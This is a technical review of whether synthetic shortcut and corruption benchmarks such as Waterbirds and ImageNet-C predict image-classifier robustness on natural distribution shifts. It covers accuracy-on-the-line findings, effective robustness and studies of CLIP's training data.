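# Whether synthetic shortcut benchmarks predict robustness under natural distribution shift

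## What is a synthetic shortcut test, and what would it have to predict?

A synthetic shortcut test is a set of images that researchers edit or assemble to measure how much an image classifier relies on an incidental cue, such as the background, instead of on the object itself. These tests are cheap to build, and they are exact because the builders know which cue has changed and by how much. But most people who use a classifier care about how it will perform on ordinary photographs from a new place, a new camera or a later year. To study whether the tests predict that performance, researchers have mainly used ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that was for years the standard measure of image classifiers.

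The most widely used of these tests is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds against forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a common neural network, to tell the two types apart, then tested it on new birds, with half of each type on water and half on land. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

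Both figures can be true because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each combination by its share of the training data, so the mismatched birds count for only about a twentieth of the average. A network that got every one of them wrong could still average 95%.

The association between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated cue that the model relies on. A network could in principle train on Waterbirds and ignore the water, so a spurious correlation in the data does not guarantee a shortcut in the model. In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. A group is one combination of label and cue. The 97.3% is an ID accuracy because it weights each group by its share of the training data. The 60.0%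 is the worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Nothing unusual happened in the training. Sagawa and colleagues used empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary procedure, which picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

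Here x is an image, y its label and ℓ a penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula does not distinguish a bird from the lake behind it, so training can favor any cue that lowers the average penalty. It is less obvious why a network would use the lake when the bird's shape is enough to determine the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that models trained with ERM pick up the spurious cue even in tasks where the genuine one is fully sufficient and easy to learn. In one of their experiments, on handwritten digits, OOD accuracy fell as they strengthened the correlation between the spurious cue and the label in the training data.

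Statisticians call any non-causal correlation "spurious," whether it comes from chance or from a third variable, but that meaning can mislead here. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead object to a cue because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalize, a person would not use it, or using it does harm. Of these objections, only the failure to generalize matters for robustness. For example, cows stand on grass in most of the world, and the association fails only when a cow is somewhere like a desert.

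### How researchers build the tests

Waterbirds is a planted-correlation benchmark, which ties a chosen cue to the label in training and breaks the tie at test time. Coloured MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is a harsher case. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that read every digit correctly would score only 75%. Colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training but is usually wrong at test time, and an ERM network's accuracy falls from 87.4% to 17.1%, well below chance. UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), has two planted cues. It shows city and country cars against city or country scenes, alongside a second object such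 as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each cue matches the car 95% of the time. Having two cues makes it possible to test whether reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on the other.

In a second family of tests, researchers alter only the test images, so they can test any trained model. Any reliance on a shortcut that they find comes from the model's original training data.

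- In a cue-conflict test, two cues point to different labels. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface of another, to make such things as a cat with elephant skin. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue: 22% for ResNet-50, 96% for people. The same group's Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of every ImageNet picture with that of a random painting.
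- Exchanged backgrounds test reliance on scenery. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, pasted each object onto a background from its own class (Mixed-Same) and onto one from a random class (Mixed-Rand). The difference in accuracy is the score. Both versions carry the scars of cutting and pasting, so the scars alone cannot explain the gap. The method is still in use: *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the two versions of each image so that the object's pixels, position and size stay fixed.
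- ImageNet-W adds a watermark. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry Chinese lettering across the middle, and they laid similar lettering over every image in the standard test set. ResNet-50 dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%.

The third family of tests contains no planted shortcut. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of distortion (noise, blur, simulated weather, digital artefacts) to ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. Every class gets the same distortions, so they give no hint of the label. A model may score low because it relies on a fragile cue, or merely because the images have become hard to make out. ImageNet-C is relevant here because it is the best-studied synthetic proxy for natural shift, and because Hendrycks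 and Dietterich offered it as a predictor, writing that progress on it "should indicate general robustness gains".

### The natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, drew the line that most later work follows. A shift is synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness, and natural if the test set contains only unmodified images. The main natural ones are these:

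- ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of 10,000 photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.
- ObjectNet holds 50,000 photographs of objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, reported a drop of 40–45% compared with other benchmarks.
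- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong and that people could still recognize.
- ImageNet-R holds paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch holds drawings of ImageNet's classes.
- WILDS and DomainBed are collections of datasets in which researchers train on some sources and test on others. WILDS includes tissue slides from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data, and both include animal pictures from automatic camera traps at new locations.

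"Natural" here means unedited, not necessarily realistic. An image of a goldfish sculpture counts as natural, while a photograph with a new background pasted in counts as synthetic. Natural shifts also vary enormously in size. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists ImageNetV2 among the in-distribution tests, whereas Taori and colleagues count it as a natural shift. A finding that a synthetic score predicts "natural robustness" therefore means little unless the reader knows which datasets were used to measure that robustness.

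### What "predicts" can mean

People who say a synthetic test predicts real-world robustness may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The most common claim is that models that score well on the synthetic test are also robust on natural data. To check this, researchers run a large set of trained models (the model pool) on both tests and see whether models that score higher on one also tend to score higher on the other. They usually summarize the result with a correlation coefficient. Bell and Wang point out that "correlation" in "spurious correlation" means any tendency of two things to occur together, while a correlation between two tests is normally a specific number.

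Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For models with synthetic scores x and natural scores y, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. A model that is above average on both tests, or below average on both, adds to the top line. One that is above on one and below on the other subtracts from it. The bottom line rescales the result to run from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight line through the other accounts for. Taori and colleagues found r = 0.24 between robustness to image distortions and robustness on ImageNetV2, which leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. For adversarial attacks, tiny pixel changes computed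 to fool a model, they found −0.05, which is practically nothing.

Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it measures only whether the two tests put the models in the same order. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a synthetic test and 40, 41, 43, 50 and 70 on a natural one. Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson's is 0.87 because the points lie on a curve. The ranking is enough for choosing the best of several models, but predicting how accurate a model will be after the shift requires the line relating the two scores.

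Either number depends on which models are in the pool. If they range from very weak to very strong, scores on almost any two vision tests will correlate, because stronger models tend to do better on both. Convincing evidence for the claim about models therefore has to control for ID accuracy. Effective robustness does this by measuring OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts, and Taori and colleagues used it to compute both of their coefficients.

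A developer choosing how to train a model cares about a different claim, that a mitigation method that wins on a synthetic shortcut benchmark will also win under natural shift. Mitigation methods are training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. For example, Sagawa and colleagues proposed group DRO, which minimizes the error of the worst group instead of the average error. With early stopping, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds. A correlation across assorted models cannot establish the claim, because the models differ in size, architecture and training data all at once. The evidence has to come from matched comparisons that train the same network on the same data, with and without each method, and compare the methods' gains over ERM on both kinds of test.

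Such comparisons are hard to arrange. Group DRO needs a group label for each training image, and ImageNet has no labels for shortcuts, so Li and colleagues could run methods of that type only on UrbanCars. Taori and colleagues left DRO out of their study of 204 models because they knew of no ImageNet model trained that way. The benchmark also gives these methods an advantage in tuning. Sagawa and colleagues tuned their methods on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, which they could build because they controlled the pasting. Most practitioners would have a skewed validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier on one.

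The remaining claim is that the shortcut a test exposes in a model causes errors when people use that model. Researchers can examine this with one model and one cue, without a correlation across a pool of models. A correlation could miss the effect, because if every model in the pool relied on watermarks to the same degree, their watermark scores would not vary and so could not correlate with anything. To support the claim, researchers need unmodified images, of the sort the model will be used on, in which the cue is misleading. They need to count how often such images occur and how often the model fails on them, and then show that the cue is to blame, ideally by changing only the cue and seeing the prediction change.

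Few studies supply all of that. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs for ImageNet-A and saw classifiers apparently mistaking the setting for the object, linking hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. The errors occurred on real photographs, but the explanation is based only on inspection. The photographs were also candidates because a network had failed on them, so they can't show how common the problem is. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps of the network's activity showed that it had picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The heatmaps identify a shortcut in a realistic setting, but they don't measure how many patients the network would misdiagnose.

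The carton watermark comes closer. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's standard test set has the lettering, and ResNet-50 gets only 48% of them right, against 76% across all classes. When Li and colleagues added the watermark, accuracy on the class rose by 40 points, so the low score isn't just because cartons are hard to recognize. The network does use the lettering, and its absence plausibly lowers accuracy on unedited photographs of cartons. How much the same shortcut harms the other 999 classes in use depends on how often such lettering appears in the photographs people submit, which no edited test set can measure.

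## Why does accuracy on one test set predict accuracy on another?

On many natural shifts, a model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to within one or two percentage points, regardless of the type of model. A synthetic shortcut score is therefore useful for predicting robustness only if it adds information beyond ID accuracy.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. They trained many models on one dataset, then tested each on held-out images from that dataset (ID) and on images from another source (OOD). They then plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The models included neural networks and methods that predate deep learning, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small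 photographs in ten classes.

On most shifts, the points fell close to a rising straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | What changes at test time | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, similar collection process (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
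| CIFAR-10 | Pictures drawn from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog (CIFAR-10-C) | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects (YCB-Objects) | New textures and lighting | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photographs (iWildCam-WILDS), models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
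| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models lose accuracy predictably under shift, so the lines do not follow the diagonal, where a model would score equally well on both tests. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the full set. Each change moved models along the same line.

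Taori and colleagues had found the same pattern in 78 ImageNet models trained without special attention to robustness. The r² was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, a small set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

Both groups rescaled the axes before fitting because a one-point gain in accuracy removes a larger share of a model's errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(x/(1−x)), which has nearly the same shape. The trend is clearer after rescaling but doesn't depend on it, since R²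 was already 0.98 with plain percentages on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2.

Even when R² is high, predictions can misrank the best models, because R² measures errors relative to the spread of accuracies across the whole pool. If OOD accuracies in a pool have a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.996 still allows typical errors of about one point, which could reverse the order of two leading models half a point apart.

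The pool of models can also produce a high R² by itself. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou et al., 2025) trained classifiers on census records that a language model had turned into numerical vectors. Many of the classifiers collapsed and gave the same answer for every person. A collapsed classifier's accuracy equals the share of that answer in the test data, so these classifiers clustered at one point on the plot and inflated the correlation. The data were tables, not images, but any pool with a cluster of broken models carries the same risk.

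### Where the fit is loose

The clearest exception among the natural shifts is Camelyon17-WILDS, where the OOD tissue slides come from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50% (chance on this two-way task) and 95% at the new hospital. R² was only 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not improve it. Training with random colour changes that imitate differences in staining raised R² to 0.77.

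Some of the scatter may come from the test set, whose many image patches come from only ten slides. Patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling a CIFAR test set with altered copies of a few pictures. The fit was poor, with an R² of 0.66, but R² rose to 0.94 when they used hundreds of different pictures per class.

A flawed ID test can also weaken the prediction. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so when an early version of iWildCam-WILDS split photographs at random between training and ID testing, near-copies of training pictures ended up in the ID test. As a result, ID accuracy was a much weaker predictor of accuracy on new cameras.

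ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, and plotting models' accuracy on it against their ImageNet accuracy gives a bent line. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Researchers have also found distribution shifts where models with higher accuracy on the original test set tend to have lower accuracy on the shifted one.

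The strength of the correlation also varies among synthetic shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original images closely predicts accuracy on foggy ones, but with random pixel noise the R² is only 0.44. Miller and colleagues could not explain why many of the same distortions give a closer linear fit on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### How a straight line can arise

Older theory limits how far OOD accuracy can differ from ID accuracy, but models could fall anywhere within those limits. Miller and colleagues therefore built a simple model in which the two accuracies must follow a line.

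Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a list of d numbers x. Given the label, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum. It is right when yθᵀx is positive. That quantity is normally distributed with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so

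$$\text{acc}(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right)$$

The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio because it divides the average evidence for the right answer by the random variation in that evidence. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides shows that the classifier's probit accuracy equals this ratio.

Now let the data shift. The mean becomes αμ + κΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. Putting the new values into the formula gives

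$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier, because the shift multiplies each classifier's signal by α and its noise by γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The accuracy drops differ, but both probit scores shrink by 30%.

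The last term would push individual classifiers off the line, but it stays small under the assumption that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000, and at their settings the term is typically about 0.05 on the probit scale, or 1.4 points of accuracy for a classifier near 80%. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation.

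A shortcut can violate this assumption. If Δ is the direction that separates water from forest, classifiers trained on data like Waterbirds have put weight on it, so the last term is no longer small. If they rely on the background to different degrees, they scatter around the line, and a test of background reliance could predict which ones fall below it. If they all rely on it equally, the term is the same for all of them and the whole line moves down. A tight fit therefore suggests that models with similar ID accuracy rely about equally on the cues the shift disturbs, though they may all still use shortcuts.

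The model also explains why noise can weaken the linear fit. If the original data vary more in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in every direction most hurts classifiers that depend on directions with little variation, so no single slope fits all classifiers. When Miller and colleagues matched the added noise to the variation in CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. That is good evidence for this part of the explanation, but real photographs are not two normal distributions, and the theory does not predict which natural shifts will produce a linear relationship.

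### Robustness beyond the line

If accuracy on the shifted test mostly follows from ordinary accuracy, a high score there is no sign of special robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model sits above the line. They fit a baseline β to standard models, so that β(x) is the expected accuracy under shift for a model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected accuracy:

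$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one.

In their paper, one model (A) falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another (B) falls from 90% to 76%. We need a baseline to compute ρ, so we will use an invented one in which standard models follow logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6.

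| | acc₁ | logit(acc₁) | minus 0.6 | Expected acc₂ | Actual acc₂ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1.386 | 0.786 | 68.7% | 75% | +6.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 2.197 | 1.597 | 83.2% | 76% | −7.2 points |

Model A has higher effective robustness, but model B is more accurate on the shifted images, so someone choosing between them for those images would pick B. Researchers use effective robustness to test whether a training method does something that ordinary improvements do not.

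A useless change can also increase effective robustness. Suppose a model lies exactly on the invented line, with 90% accuracy on the first test set and 83.2% on the second. If it instead guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half of the images, its accuracies fall to about 45% and 42%. The line predicts only 31% on the second test set for a model with 45% on the first, so the guessing model has an effective robustness of nearly 11 points.

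Taori and colleagues guard against this with a companion measure, relative robustness:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

Here f′ is the model after some intervention and f is the same model without it. For the half-guessing model, τ is about −42 points. Effective and relative robustness also disagree in practice. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which counts a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but their relative robustness, averaged over the ResNet-50 versions, was −8.5 points. The networks lost little accuracy between a frame and its neighbours, but they started from much lower accuracy.

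Ordinary accuracy alone can make two robustness tests correlate strongly. Suppose a synthetic score correlates with ImageNet accuracy at 0.9. ObjectNet accuracy correlates with ImageNet accuracy at about 0.975 (r² = 0.95). If the synthetic test and ObjectNet have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.975, or about 0.88. A paper could report this correlation as strong evidence for the synthetic test, although the figure contains no information about shortcuts.

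A partial correlation removes the shared part. With S for the synthetic score, N for the natural one and A for ordinary accuracy, it is

$$r_{SN\cdot A}=\frac{r_{SN}-r_{SA}\,r_{NA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{NA}^2)}}$$

In the example, the partial correlation is 0. If the correlation between the two tests were 0.93 instead of 0.88, the partial correlation would be 0.54. A small difference in the raw correlation can therefore separate a useless predictor from a useful one. However, controlling for accuracy can overcorrect. If a model became more accurate because it stopped relying on a misleading cue, the correction hides part of that benefit.

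### Models trained on web images

Until 2021, few ImageNet models stood clearly above the line. Most of the accurate models that did were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2 and similar shifts, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and −0.2 for one trained on 300 million Google images.

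CLIP models lost 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost 12. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, teaching it to match each image to its caption. CLIP can sort pictures into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet, which is called zero-shot classification. It does this by comparing each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

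CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards correct matches between images and captions.

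"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions makes models more robust. It recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, then compared models trained on the pictures with this text, as CLIP is, to models trained on the same pictures with class labels. When accuracy under shift was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both sets of models fell on roughly the same line for most shifts, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text half of OpenAI's trained model raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The models trained on captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so this experiment alone could have missed a benefit that appears at higher accuracy.

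A second experiment removed most of the language instead. YFCC-15M is a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose titles or descriptions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its effective robustness was about the same as that of CLIP trained on the same collection. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

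The other candidates had little effect. Over a hundred combinations of prompts changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no gain. Earlier experiments had shown that training on random fractions of ImageNet moves models along the line, though they could not test training on hundreds of millions of images. The remaining explanation is the source of the images. The YFCC experiment supports this directly, because changing the source moved models off the ImageNet line with or without a language model.

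What makes one source better than another is less clear. Fang and colleagues credit a more diverse set of images, but they did not vary diversity by itself. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained networks on different parts of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs. With the total number of images fixed, four times as many classes made no difference, and neither did up to three times as many subtypes within each class. Pretraining on objects helped as much as pretraining on animals, although the task was to recognize animals.

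Ramanujan and colleagues found that the number of pretraining images affected robustness most. Pretraining on 25,000 images helped noticeably, while 5,000 gave about the same robustness as no pretraining. This is consistent with the finding that ImageNet models trained on more ImageNet images stay on the same linear trend between the two test accuracies, because Ramanujan and colleagues added images from outside the task. They studied fine-tuned models on a single shift, so their result may not carry over to zero-shot CLIP.

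The choice of baseline test also affects which models look robust. ImageNet is an in-distribution test for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on web images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the baseline, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the baseline was accuracy on held-out YFCC images. A model tends to score lower on a test that does not match its training data, so a prediction based on that score underestimates its accuracy under shift and makes its actual accuracy look impressive.

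Their remedy was to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies together. On the logit scale this means fitting a plane instead of a line:

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx w_1\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_1)+w_2\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_2)+b$$

In this equation, acc₁ and acc₂ are accuracies on the two ID tests, one for each source of training data, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted numbers. For 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION web images, or a mixture of the two, using this equation raised R² from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero.

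A plane that predicts accuracy from two in-distribution (ID) tests always fits at least as well as a line that uses one of them, so the better test is on models that were not used in the fitting. Shi and colleagues ran this test on CLIP models that others had trained on LAION. Average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with one ID test to 1.3 with two. On ImageNet-R, 7.5 points remained, so the plane did not fully predict accuracy there.

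These results fit with those of Fang and colleagues, which also point to the training data. CLIP does recognize more drawings than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. But Shi and colleagues dispute that CLIP performs better on unfamiliar images in general, since its training data may have made drawings more familiar. Their method needs a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders cannot build when a company keeps its data private.

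Pooling ImageNet-trained and web-trained models can mislead researchers who study synthetic tests. If the web-trained models do better on both a synthetic test and ImageNet-R, the two scores will correlate across the pool even after correcting for ImageNet accuracy. That correlation may only reflect which models were trained on web data.

### Models since 2025

Newer results suggest that ordinary accuracy still explains much of the difference between related models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on generated images with steadily increasing disturbances such as snow, and larger models did better on it. After a correction for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy in one family of networks was −0.358, so size brought no benefit beyond higher ID accuracy. This result covers only one family under a synthetic shift, so it is a limited check on the linear trends seen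 under natural shift.

Absolute accuracy under shift has risen a lot. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained small classifiers on top of existing image encoders with 16 ImageNet pictures per class, then tested them unchanged on four shifted sets. The best encoder averaged 82.8%, against 61.6% for the best earlier method built on CLIP. Those averages don't show whether the new encoder is more accurate under shift than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, because testing that requires a baseline suited to its training data.

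Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that recent models approach the maximum score on older OOD benchmarks, and that models trained on web data may already have seen the distortions in those benchmarks. High scores could then reflect familiarity with the distortions. If every model scores near the maximum, the scores also vary too little for a correlation to mean much.

Ordinary accuracy can also fail to predict performance on a test built around one misleading cue. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 18 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether particular objects were present. They ranked the models by errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often each model reported absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was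 −0.15. Part of the mismatch could come from the scoring, since a model that rarely answers yes will rarely report an absent object.

One proposed explanation is that a model's error on new data is roughly its ordinary error plus its reliance on a cue multiplied by how often that cue misleads. In the random-object tests, the cue was the scene, which misled on only about 2% of questions. A model whose error rate rises by 30 points when the scene misleads would lose 0.6 points of accuracy there, but 24 points on a test where the scene misleads on 80% of questions.

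## Do artificially distorted images predict robustness to natural shifts?

The largest direct test of a synthetic proxy used distortions such as blur, noise and simulated fog rather than planted shortcuts. After a correction for ordinary accuracy, a model's robustness to these distortions only weakly predicted its robustness on newly collected photographs, but it was a better predictor for paintings and video frames.

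### The largest comparison

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 20 distortions at up to five severities, several adversarial attacks, and stylized images. For each shift, they fitted a line to the standard models and measured how far above it every other model's accuracy was, which they called effective robustness. They correlated effective robustness on the synthetic shifts with that on the natural ones.

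The correlation excludes the standard models. They define the baseline for measuring effective robustness, so their own effective robustness is close to zero everywhere. Of the remaining 116 models, 86 have some change meant to make them robust and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

This produced the correlations with ImageNetV2 given earlier, 0.24 for distortions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. If the 116 models were independent draws, the 95% interval for the first would be

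$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.24)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{116-3}}\right)\approx(0.06,\ 0.40)$$

The models are not independent. For example, 27 of them are nine networks, each with three sizes of the same smoothing filter. If the pool held only as much information as 40 independent models, the interval for the correlation would widen to between −0.08 and 0.51. Even then, a strong correlation would be unlikely.

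For example, two ResNet-50s had high effective robustness on ImageNet-C's artificial distortions but almost none on ImageNetV2, a natural shift. One, trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, had 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and −0.08 on ImageNetV2. The other, trained directly on four of the distortions, had 13.3 and 0.05.

The ImageNetV2 result calls for some caution because effective robustness there ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly half a point, and random error of this kind weakens correlations. If it made up half of the variation on ImageNetV2, the underlying correlation would be about 0.34 instead of 0.24, which would still account for only 12% of the variation.

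A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the study, objected to ImageNetV2 as the main example and preferred ObjectNet, whose photographs differ more obviously from ImageNet's. But the synthetic tests are worse predictors on ObjectNet, where the correlation was −0.01 for distortions and −0.26 for attacks.

### Single distortions

An average over many distortions could hide a few useful ones, so Taori and colleagues also correlated each distortion separately with each natural shift. The table shows a selection of the results. The two video columns come from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. One scores the model on a single frame from each video, and the other scores its worst answer among neighbouring frames.

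| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst neighbouring frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all distortions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness, published files | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Brightness, computed afresh | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Colour saturation, published files | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
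| Gaussian blur, published files | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise, published files | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Fog, published files | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Stylized images | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

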